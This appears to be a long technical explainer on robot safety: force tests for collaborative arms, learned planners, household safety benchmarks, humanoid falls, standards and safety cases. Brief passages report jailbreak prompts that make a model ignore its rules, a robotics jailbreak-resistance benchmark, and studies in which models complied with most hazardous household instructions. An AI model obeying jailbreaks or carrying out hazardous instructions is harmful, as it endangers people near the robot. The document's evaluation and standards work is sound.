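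Using the wrong spring can easily cause a larger error than the differences between devices. DGUV's *Development and evaluation of a metrological concept for collaborative robots* reports that companies often use only two springs, with the hardest spring constant, because changing springs is awkward. In the spring model, testing a chest contact with the hand's 75 N/mm spring instead of a 25 N/mm one overstates the peak force by 73%. DGUV warns that, despite this overestimate, a robot set up from such measurements may load people more than the limits permit.

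### Measured forces and the simple formula

Svarny and colleagues made 934 measurements with the UR10e and a KUKA arm. At the same speed, the collision force could more than double from one part of the workspace to another, and it was greatest low down and close to the base. The half-mass rule in ISO/TS 15066 can't account for this variation.

The team fitted an equation to the measurements that predicts force from speed, height and distance from the base. For the UR10e, it gives these values for two places in the tested area:

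| Distance from base, height | Speed | Fitted to measurements | ISO/TS 15066 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m, 0.14 m | 0.30 m/s | 387 N | 318 N |
| 0.89 m, 0.46 m | 0.30 m/s | 210 N | 318 N |
| 0.70 m, 0.14 m | 0.26 m/s | 342 N | 280 N |

The last row is the most worrying because the formula permits 0.26 m/s for a brief contact with a trapped hand, yet the force at that spot would exceed the limit by more than a fifth. An integrator who calculated the speed but skipped the measurement would complete the paperwork correctly and still have an unsafe robot.

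The researchers also report that the UR10e could move at 0.36 m/s at a favourable spot, almost three times the 0.13 m/s from the formula. Most of that gain comes from comparing the robot's force with a limit of 280 N instead of 140 N, which they did because it bounced back after each impact. The gain is about 40% when the formula also uses the 280 N limit.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires physical measurements to validate contact limits and doesn't accept simulation or calculation as a substitute. Simulation may still help the integrator find places where contact could occur. The results for the UR10e support the requirement for physical measurements, although they come from downward impacts with one part of the arm.

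### When the planner chooses a new path every time

A robot running a fixed program brings its gripper down at the same few spots, and the integrator can test all of them. If the robot replans its motion each cycle, the robot's elbow may pass the worker in one handover and its gripper in the next, with a different posture and speed each time. Passing a test at one contact point is then little evidence that later contacts will be within limits.

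Testing every combination of position, speed, direction and contact surface isn't practical. Svarny and colleagues used a grid of about 25 positions and five speeds for a single direction and contact surface. Covering six directions and four surfaces would increase the number of combinations from about 125 to about 3,000, not counting repeats.

One alternative is to test a worst-case envelope. Safety functions confine the planner to a zone and a top speed, and the integrator measures the most dangerous contacts within those limits. The planner can then change its path freely, as long as the tests included the worst case. However, a single top speed can make the robot slower than necessary in the safer parts of the zone. In the fitted map of the UR10e, the force near the base and close to the table is about 400 N at 0.20 m/s, the slowest speed tested. In the far upper corner, the arm could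 move at about 0.40 m/s and stay within the 280 N limit. Keeping people or the tool out of the space near the base would help much more than slowing the arm everywhere.

The integrator can also test a sample of positions and speeds. Svarny and colleagues fitted their force map to measurements at nine positions and three speeds, then checked it at other points. It underestimated the force by at most 3.6% for the UR10e and 9.3% for the KUKA arm, and they suggest adding 10% to its predictions. But they don't expect the map to hold for other postures or directions, which a planner may choose.

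Random sampling requires fewer assumptions about the physics. If 300 randomly chosen motions from the planner all pass, the integrator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such motions would fail. A software update that changes which motions the planner tends to produce would invalidate the sample. Even a 1% failure rate is high if the motions that fail are the ones that bring the arm closest to the worker.

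A robot can instead enforce the limit while it moves. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes a robot that estimates the force of a possible impact and adjusts how readily it reacts to contact. In 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s, a certified device measured an average of 98 N with a spread of ±44 N, against a limit of 140 N for lasting contact. The paper concludes that the method is conservative and safe by the ISO standard. An average below the limit doesn't establish that, because every reading has to stay within the limit. If ±44 N is a standard deviation and the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in six would exceed 140 N.

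When a method calculates the robot's limit from an estimate of contact force, tests have to show that the estimate never falls below the measured force across the postures and tools the robot will use. SARA shield passed 100 such measurements of trapped contact. With this method, the software that calculates the limit performs a safety function itself, whereas an envelope can rely on an ordinary certified speed and zone monitor.

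For the bench, the envelope is the better choice for now. The handover zone is small, so a low speed there adds little time, and the integrator can test its worst points in a day.

### Changes and periodic checks

A new gripper requires new contact tests, and a heavier part requires new contact and stopping tests. Moving the scanner affects the separation distance. A planner update may require no new physical tests if the old ones covered the whole envelope and the safety settings haven't changed, but the integrator should confirm both conditions.

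Whoever makes the change should at least repeat the tests it could affect and record the new checksum. The employer must make sure this happens, and may take on the manufacturer's duties if the modification is substantial. The EU's 2009 directive on work equipment requires employers to have competent people inspect equipment after installation and after events such as modifications, accidents or long periods without use. It also requires periodic inspections of equipment that can deteriorate dangerously.

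On the bench, the brakes wear, dust collects on the scanner's window, and someone may push a cabinet into the 500 mm of free space beside the arm, all without changing the checksum. Repeating the original stopping test with the same part, speed and posture shows whether the arm now takes longer to stop. The interval between tests should depend on how quickly components wear and how much margin the separation distance has. Measuring devices also need checking, since Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that ageing pads caused some of the differences between their devices.

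### What accident records can show

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Larry Layne, US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, 2023) found 41 deaths. About four in five involved stationary robots. In a similar share, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that American employers file with OSHA. Fifty-four involved stationary robots and mostly caused finger amputations or fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused broken legs and feet.

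These records give good reason to test the restart interlock and the manual reset carefully, since a worker may be beside the arm when it starts again. They are much less useful for checking contact limits, because employers file severe injury reports for hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, so a painful knock from a force-limited arm won't appear. The counts also don't distinguish collaborative applications from fenced ones or include the hours people spent near robots, so nobody can use them to calculate an accident rate for collaborative applications.

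Performance level d requires that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three million hours of operation without one. That is 1,500 benches running for 2,000 hours each, with someone recording every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody.

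## Learned planners, humanoids and homes

The bench arm's safety functions monitor distance, speed and force, but not what the arm is holding. In a kitchen, a robot could carry a pan of hot oil at 0.2 m/s, touch nobody, and set the pan down at the edge of a low table beside a two-year-old. Every measurement would stay within its limit, but the child could pull the pan over.

Factories mostly avoid this problem because an integrator decides in advance what the arm will handle, and can add a holder for sharp parts or a guard for hot ones. Newer robots take instructions in ordinary language and choose their own actions, so nobody has listed the objects beforehand. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, interprets the scene and picks the next step. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also produces the robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced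 Google DeepMind's newest model of this kind in November.

### Rules in plain language

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense rules such as keeping soft toys off a hot stove. There are too many such rules to write by hand, so the Google DeepMind team had AI models write them.

The process starts with an ordinary photo of a home or office. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator makes it. The model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. Software combines the rules into a "constitution", a text that precedes every request to the robot's model. Another step looks for cases in which a rule gives the wrong result, and amends the rule. For example, a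 ban on injuring people would also stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery.

The team used the same process, along with hospital injury reports, to build the first ASIMOV benchmark. A model judges whether an instruction is undesirable or breaks the constitution, and the score is the share of its answers that match people's. The researchers also told the model to swap good and bad, to imitate a compromised system.

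| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The last constitution had the highest average score, 84.3%, and most of its advantage comes from the swapped test. In normal use it improved the score by only four percentage points, and about one answer in eight was still wrong. It is also about 300,000 characters long, which slows every decision.

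A model still has to interpret rules written in ordinary language, and it is the same kind of model whose mistakes the rules are meant to prevent. In a live test, a model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues state that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

They also propose a "safety brain", an isolated model that checks each command before the robot carries it out. They tried such a check on seven harmful driving commands from successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Several versions caught all seven. But the test contained no harmless commands, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well.

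### From a sentence to a formula

Software can check a rule automatically once every term in it has a measurable meaning. In the temporal logic that model checkers use, a rule for the pan could be

$$G\,\big((\text{pan hot} \wedge \text{child within 1 m}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{release}\big)$$

To implement the rule that a robot must never let go of a hot pan within a metre of a child, an engineer has to decide what temperature counts as hot, justify the one-metre distance, and choose which sensor will identify a child.

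The formula also has a gap, because the child may walk up to the pan a minute later. A second rule can cover what happens after the robot lets go:

$$G\,\big((\text{pan hot} \wedge \text{release}) \rightarrow (\text{guard pan}\;U\;\text{pan cool})\big)$$

Here U means "until", so the robot has to guard the pan until it cools. Writing the rule this way exposes such gaps before anyone builds the robot, but it doesn't help if the camera mistakes the child for a doll.

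Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, use logical conditions of this kind to train a robot. Some apply to a single moment:

$$\phi(s,a) = 1 \iff P_s(s) \wedge P_a(a) \wedge R(s,a)$$

A value of 1 marks a violation, which occurs when the state s meets one condition, the action a meets another, and the two together create a risk. For example, if the stove is on (the state) and the robot reaches forward (the action), its hand could touch the stove. Other conditions cover a sequence of events, such as hitting an obstacle that the robot saw earlier but can no longer see.

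The researchers defined five groups of hazards: tight corners, obstacles outside the camera's view, fragile items near the target, objects that could easily fall, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

### Training under a cost cap

The SafeVLA team trained a simulated household robot to find objects, pick them up and fetch them. It drew on 150,000 computer-generated indoor scenes. Each violation costs one point, and training uses a constrained Markov decision process, which caps the average cost. In its standard form, the calculation is

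$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-J_r(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\theta) - b_i\big)\right]$$

J_r is the expected reward for the policy with parameters θ, J_c is the expected cost of one type of violation, and b is the cap on that cost. The weight λ rises while the cost exceeds the cap, which increases the penalty for violations until the robot learns to avoid them.

The table compares SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for success at the task.

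| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and fetch it | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Total safety cost fell by 83.58%, and the success rate rose by about three percentage points on average. When the researchers set impossible tasks, the SafeVLA robot had an average safety cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the FLaRe robot. This is the most encouraging result, because a robot that behaves safely only when it succeeds would be little use in a home.

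The robot that fetches objects still breaks a safety rule about eight times per run. Zhang and colleagues capped its violations at 20% of FLaRe's, so the limit depends on another robot's violations and has no link to injuries. Bumping into a door counts the same as touching a lit stove. None of the five hazard groups concerns contact with a person.

The results also depend on familiar surroundings. The researchers report that SafeVLA eliminated runs with a cost above 10, but the average cost rose to 15.3 when they changed the colours in the fetching scenes, so some of those runs must have exceeded 10. The policy also avoided obstacles in a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot, as it had in simulation, but the researchers give no failure rate.

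Newer methods reduce unsafe behavior further. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot inside a model that predicts video of the results of its actions, so the robot can make its mistakes in the model. *ShieldVLA* (2026) learns to estimate which states the robot can still recover from, and prioritizes recovery over the task when the robot is near an unsafe state. Across five benchmarks, it reports a penalty for unsafe behavior that is 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. However, its safety scores come from a vision-language model, and its boundary between safe and unsafe states is a learned estimate, unlike the reachable sets that SARA shield calculates.

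None of this training stops a bad action at the moment the robot chooses it, so *VLSA* (2025) adds a separate layer that enforces explicit limits while the robot runs. Such a layer can keep the robot's hand away from an obstacle, but someone still has to specify that a child near a hot pan is a hazard.

### ASIMOV-2.0 and later tests

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of the benchmark, which tests whether models notice danger and respect a robot's physical limits. Its 319 text scenarios and 287 generated videos are based on reports from about 100 US emergency departments, and it also includes 164 images.

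GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in the text scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They were worse at judging the effect of an action, with a best score of 74%. In the videos, the models had to name the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 s on average, and a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time.

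The image test is closest to the limits on an industrial robot. A model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kg and that anything from 10 to 20 kg needs both arms, and then has to point to the objects it may pick up. The models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the rule concerned the shape or type of the gripper. After training on only 200 further examples, a robotics model broke the rules less often than any of these models, so a lack of relevant training data was probably part of the problem.

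Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures how well a model that directs a robot coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. A third test, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed in November. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google reported 99.5% resistance for its model Gemini 4 Argon. If each attack had an independent 0.5% chance of success, someone who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

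Other groups have built their own household tests. In SafeAgentBench, from 2024, robots refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). In IS-Bench, prompting models to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) provide open-source software for running such evaluations on robots and use it to test six systems based on leading language models.

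Most of these tests examine what a model recognises or refuses. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review from November, finds little work that measures the physical damage a robot does while acting. One exception is RoboRisk, which measures harm in simulation and on a real robot arm.

### A score and a failure rate

Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps in their results will help AI systems meet ISO 13849-1. The standard's performance levels limit dangerous failures per hour of use, which a benchmark score does not measure because it is the share of test questions a model answers correctly.

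If a kitchen robot decided once a minute where to put something, and every wrong decision could injure someone, it could make at most one wrong decision in 60 million and stay within performance level d. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 180 million decisions without an error. A perfect score on all 164 images in ASIMOV-2.0 would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.8%, which is about one error an hour at that pace.

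Even that assumes the images resemble what the robot will see. The benchmark deliberately contains many rare and difficult scenes, so a robot whose model fails 40% of the image tests won't necessarily make a mistake in 40% of its everyday decisions. Nobody can convert the score into an hourly rate without knowing how often each kind of scene occurs in real homes.

A model's misjudgement is also a systematic fault, so two identical models checking each other would probably make many of the same mistakes. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. Safeguards can cover each other's gaps only if those gaps are in different places. If the planner and the model that checks it both rely on a camera that can't see a child, both could miss the child.

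*ARC* (2026) makes the related objection that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests how a model behaves but doesn't certify the whole system or establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, although it also helps justify the scheme that *ARC* proposes to fill that gap.

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses. If a model keeps misjudging what its gripper can hold, the manufacturer knows what to fix. For a hazard as serious as hot oil, a measurable limit would be better evidence than a benchmark score. A temperature sensor in the gripper could prevent the robot from lifting anything above 50 °C, and engineers could give that function a performance level. But the robot would be unable to cook, and someone would still have to anticipate the hazard.

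### When standstill means falling

If the bench arm loses power, its brakes close and it stays where it is. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting their power, the usual last resort for an industrial arm, can make the robot fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect.

Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and loses power while leaning by 3°. If it falls like a rigid pole with evenly spread weight, it reaches the floor in about 1.4 s. Its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s, and the fall releases about 500 J. In comparison, the bench arm, with its effective mass of 12 kg, has 6 J of kinetic energy at 1 m/s. A real robot would fall differently because its knees and hips would fold, but the energy would still be far above that of a permitted contact.

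The separation distance also grows. A worker walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 2.2 m during the fall, and the robot can reach 1.7 m from its feet. The total is almost 4 m before allowing for reaction time or measurement errors, compared with 1.48 m for the bench arm.

| Response to a fault | What must keep working | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | The robot falls |
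| Stand still under power | Balance sensors, computer, battery and leg motors | The fault may be in one of these, or someone may bump into the robot |
| Kneel or sit, then cut the power | The same parts, until the robot is down | A person or object may be in the way |

Kneeling looks like the best way for a humanoid to stop if there is room, but it makes the balance controller part of a safety function. Industrial designers keep the parts that perform safety functions small and simple, whereas a balance controller has to coordinate many joints at once. A two-channel system can stop a robot arm by opening either of two switches, but this wouldn't keep a humanoid upright after a knee motor fails. A safety shield would have the same difficulty, because each of its failsafe trajectories would have to end in a posture that is stable without power.

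Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and identified control methods that cope with hardware failures and falls as one recent trend. Sárosi also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

### ISO 25785-1 and the gap it should fill

According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards don't cover these robots. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in factories. Yet companies already use these robots at their sites.

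ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms. The standard should address all their significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse. It excludes robots that an operator steers continuously and all robots outside industrial workplaces. A second part will cover finished installations.

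In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a guide for the French publication Robot Magazine, reports that five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots were unpublished. ISO 25785-1 had no publication date.

A company selling a walking humanoid in the EU after 20 January 2027 will have to meet the Machinery Regulation, probably without a dedicated standard to follow. It can use the general standards for risk assessment and safety controls, but must justify its own definition of a safe state.

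### China's humanoid standards

China has moved faster. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that China's market regulator has approved six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception of the surroundings, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation, and simulation platforms for testing.

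Safety is not one of the six subjects, although some of the standards may contain safety requirements. The perception standard is voluntary and is meant to make it easier to compare the functions and performance of different products. It could help a buyer choose a robot that detects people well, but it doesn't specify how close the robot may come to them.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for humanoid robot standards. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the new standards should cover safety governance, among other areas, by 2028. The draft also calls for standards on ethics and social impact.

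Some humanoids will probably start work before the standards on safety governance exist. Under a programme that began in June, the authorities want humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, and the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Where no standard settles what is safe enough, the manufacturer largely decides. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Gruendel alleges that executives dismissed several safety concerns because they wanted to bring a robot to market quickly, and that they fired him days after he raised concerns with them.

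*Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Gruendel had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". The complaint also alleges that the company presented a product safety roadmap to potential investors but treated safety as an obstacle. Figure AI denies the claims and says that it dismissed him for poor performance and will contest the suit, according to a summary by AllMind.

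These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. The warning about skulls doesn't by itself show that the robots were unsafe, since many industrial arms are strong enough to cause the same injury. The robots' safety depended more on whether a safety function of known reliability limited the force when people were nearby.

### What the industrial limits assume about people

ISO restricts ISO 10218 to workplaces with working adults, and many of the numbers behind the bench arm's limits depend on that:

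| Industrial input | Whom or what it covers | What is different in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed of 1.6 m/s | People aged 14 and over who are walking | Young children, who run and crawl |
| Contact limits based on pain | Healthy adults of working age | Children and frail people |
| Tests of established sensors such as laser scanners | Objects the size of adult body parts | Small hands and fingers |
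| Contact tests at known points | A fixed installation | Furniture, toys and people in new places every day |
| Risk assessment by an integrator | One task at one site | No integrator visits the home |

If a child ran towards the bench arm at 3 m/s, the required separation distance would be 2.25 m. Many kitchens are too small for that, so the arm would rarely move while a child was in the room. To limit force instead, an engineer would need a force limit for the child's hand or chest, along with that body part's effective mass and stiffness. The studies behind the industrial limits provide none of these for children. Dividing the adult limits by two or three would be a guess.

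Pain is also the wrong measure for some injuries, because a push too weak to hurt a healthy worker could knock over someone who uses a walking frame. Jindal and colleagues cite US figures in which falls are among the leading causes of preventable death, and more than half of such deaths happen at home. A home robot would therefore need a limit on how much it may push or startle an unsteady person, which the contact tables in ISO 10218-2 do not include.

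### What ISO 13482 adds

ISO 13482 is the main standard for these settings. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, excluding industrial and medical robots. DIN's *ISO/FDIS 13482:2025* (2025) explains that the standard responds to the particular hazards of new robots outside industry. The revision also addresses the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and adds information on the reliability of safety functions.

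In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft awaiting formal approval, and it was still unpublished in September. Considering the conditions for contact helps, but a planner also needs a numerical limit for each body part and each group of people. Those limits would be hard to set for children, because researchers can't ethically strike them with a pendulum to find their pain thresholds. Researchers might have to rely on accident data, computer models of the body or tests on tissue, all of which need large safety margins.

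ISO 25874, a broader standard at an earlier stage, was a working draft in April 2026. It is meant to contain requirements common to industrial and service robots. In its scope, ISO acknowledges that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

Until suitable limits exist, the manufacturer of a home robot has to foresee the people and rooms the robot will encounter, a job that an integrator would do for a factory. The manufacturer can reduce the risk most reliably through design, for example with a light arm, soft surfaces, weak motors and a wide base that stays upright without power. Such a robot could fold laundry or carry a cup, but it couldn't lift an adult out of bed, which is one of the jobs frail people might most want a robot to do.

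## Joining the evidence in a safety case

Once the bench arm is ready for use, the integrator has a certificate for the scanner, a model check of the restart logic, ten measured stops and a set of force readings. Each covers one part of the installation, and someone still has to use them together to show that the whole bench is safe enough. For a walking robot or a kitchen robot, the manufacturer also has to work out what evidence to collect, because no published standard lists all of it.

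A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in the nuclear, rail, aviation and defence industries.

Most safety arguments follow a pattern that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. They have data, a claim, and a warrant, which is the reason the data support the claim. For example, a bench-test reading of 252 N supports the claim that the gripper won't injure a trapped hand. The warrant is that a hand tolerates a brief force of up to 280 N. If the warrant is wrong, the claim can be false even if the reading is accurate.

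Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), GSN has six main elements: goals (the claims), strategies for breaking a claim into smaller ones, solutions (the evidence), context, assumptions and justifications.

### A short safety case for the bench

The top claim is that the bench is acceptably safe for handing over parts in automatic mode. "Acceptably safe" means here that it meets ISO 10218-2, including level d for the protective stop. The claim applies only if one trained adult works at the bench at a time, nobody runs near it, and the parts weigh up to 2 kg and have no sharp edges. Four subclaims support it:

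| Subclaim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Distance: outside the handover zone, the arm stops before anyone can reach it | Separation distance of 1.48 m at 0.89 m/s, calculated from the measured stops; model check of the restart logic | Whether anyone approaches faster than 1.6 m/s |
| Contact: in the handover zone, every contact stays within ISO's limits | Force and pressure tests at the worst points, at 0.24 m/s | Whether those limits suit this worker |
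| Sensing: the scanner detects anyone who approaches, and its signal stops the arm | Scanner certificate; trials with a test piece from every side; combined failure rate of 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Whether the scanner's view stays clear |
| Use: people keep to the stated conditions (**weakest link**) | Training records; a few shifts of observation | How people will behave in a year's time |

The subclaim about use is the weakest because the integrator can measure a braking time before delivery, but not how people will behave after months of working to production targets. The subclaims on distance and contact also depend on it, because their limits assume adults who don't run. A child running up to the arm would break that assumption, but the scanner's certificate would still be valid.

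Hawkins recommends dividing a safety case into three kinds of argument. The risk argument covers only what directly prevents harm, such as the arm stopping in time. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the calibration of the force-measuring device. Operational arguments cover what people must do during use, such as training new workers. Mixing them tends to make the document long and the hazards hard for readers to track.

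### What a performance level leaves out

Level d limits how often the bench's safety functions fail dangerously. It doesn't establish that the integrator described the operating conditions correctly, that a neural network was trained on suitable data, or that the description and the data will still be right next year. Several guidance documents for autonomous systems address these questions.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, concentrates on operating conditions. It calls for an argument that the robot is safe within its defined conditions and another that it remains safe outside them. The developer has to describe the surroundings in enough detail to capture differences that affect safety. "Door" is too vague for an office robot, because lidar may not detect a translucent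 one, and so is "people" for a driverless shuttle bus, because the risks differ for children and adults. For the bench, the description might include dark sleeves and a second worker. The developer would also have to show that the system notices when a second worker arrives and responds safely.

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that describing the operating context completely could be intractable in a complex, open environment. A family kitchen is one such environment. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so it doesn't settle how much risk a worker should bear.

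For machine-learned components, SACE refers developers to AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS's six stages, which cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment.

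Suppose the integrator replaced the scanner with a camera and a neural network that detects hands. The second stage would turn "stop before contact" into a requirement on the network, such as never missing a hand in more than three images in a row. At 25 images a second, three misses take 0.12 s, and a hand moving at 2.0 m/s covers 0.24 m in that time, so the separation distance would have to grow by at least that much. The third stage would require training and test images that include gloves and partly hidden hands. A hardware failure rate would not cover either the limit on missed detections or the choice of images.

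AMLAS is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues say large language models are not their main concern. It is therefore less useful for a kitchen robot that uses a vision-language model to decide where to put a hot pan.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) separates three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, as when a camera network triggers the protective stop. A conventional safety function can protect people from AI-controlled equipment, as when a certified speed monitor supervises a learned planner. Engineers can also use AI to help design a safety function. The distinction helps an integrator see which parts need evidence about learning.

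TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the scope is unchanged, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations about security threats. Voting on a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026, and none of the three parts appears to have been published yet.

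SACE covers only the work before deployment, so it doesn't provide for monitoring in use. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, requires an assurance case for the system's whole life cycle, as McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) point out in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*. UL 4600 lists many points for developers to consider, but UL Standards & Engagement describes its requirements as necessary and "possibly not sufficient".

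The first edition of UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020) presented a general framework, with light road vehicles as its example. The current edition is for vehicles that operate without human supervision, so the bench arm is outside its scope. The maker of a mobile factory robot could still use the standard's lists to look for omissions, but would have to add hazards such as trapping a hand.

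### A robot on a nuclear storage pond

Few developers publish their safety cases. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents one for a hypothetical robot that surveys a storage pond for spent nuclear fuel. The UK nuclear regulator and the site operator Sellafield commented on it.

The safety case's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe, which in British practice includes reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable. It divides the hazards into radiological, conventional, physical and cyber security groups, then works out the argument for one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents, and offers two ways to control it.

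The first is a set of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, a switch cuts power to the propellers. The device is simple enough that engineers can calculate its reliability, and Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that it could be used now. But the robot can't steer away from an obstacle. The ordinary control system also has to be good enough that the whiskers don't trigger constantly, because otherwise the parts would wear out or an operator might disable the whiskers.

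The second lets the robot avoid obstacles. A learned image classifier and a conventional sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, check for possible collisions, and either can trigger an avoiding manoeuvre. A rule-based program chooses the manoeuvre, and a model checker can verify its rules. The safety case relies on the conventional sensor and the rules, because Anderson and Dennis don't think it's feasible to make a safety claim for the learned parts.

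They had more trouble finding suitable tools than constructing the argument. The framework they would use to verify the rules is academic software that depends on Java, which they consider less suitable than a safety-critical language and operating system. They also knew of no tool that could check the actual program code against time limits, so they added a timer that stops the robot if the manoeuvre comes too late. Because the robot doesn't exist, parts of the case are placeholders. The case therefore shows how to organise the argument, but not whether a real project could gather the evidence.

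*Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system for a mobile robot, which the researchers tested in a nuclear inspection scenario. They considered one requirement, that the robot stop when it gets too close to an obstacle. Meeting this requirement doesn't establish that the whole robot is safe. The researchers acknowledge that stopping in a hazardous place may be unsafe, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

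For collaborative arms, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, propose argument patterns based on the robot standards. They also propose linking the safety case to data from the running robot and to a digital twin, but say that such "dynamic" safety cases are still rarely used in practice.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod Review

People who set out to argue that a robot is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, is the best-known critic to raise this problem with safety cases. Hawkins summarises three of her objections: developers look for supporting evidence and ignore the rest, write the case after finishing the design, and treat it as paperwork.

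The most cited example of a failed safety case is that of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft, so the loss is stronger evidence against careless safety cases than against the method itself.

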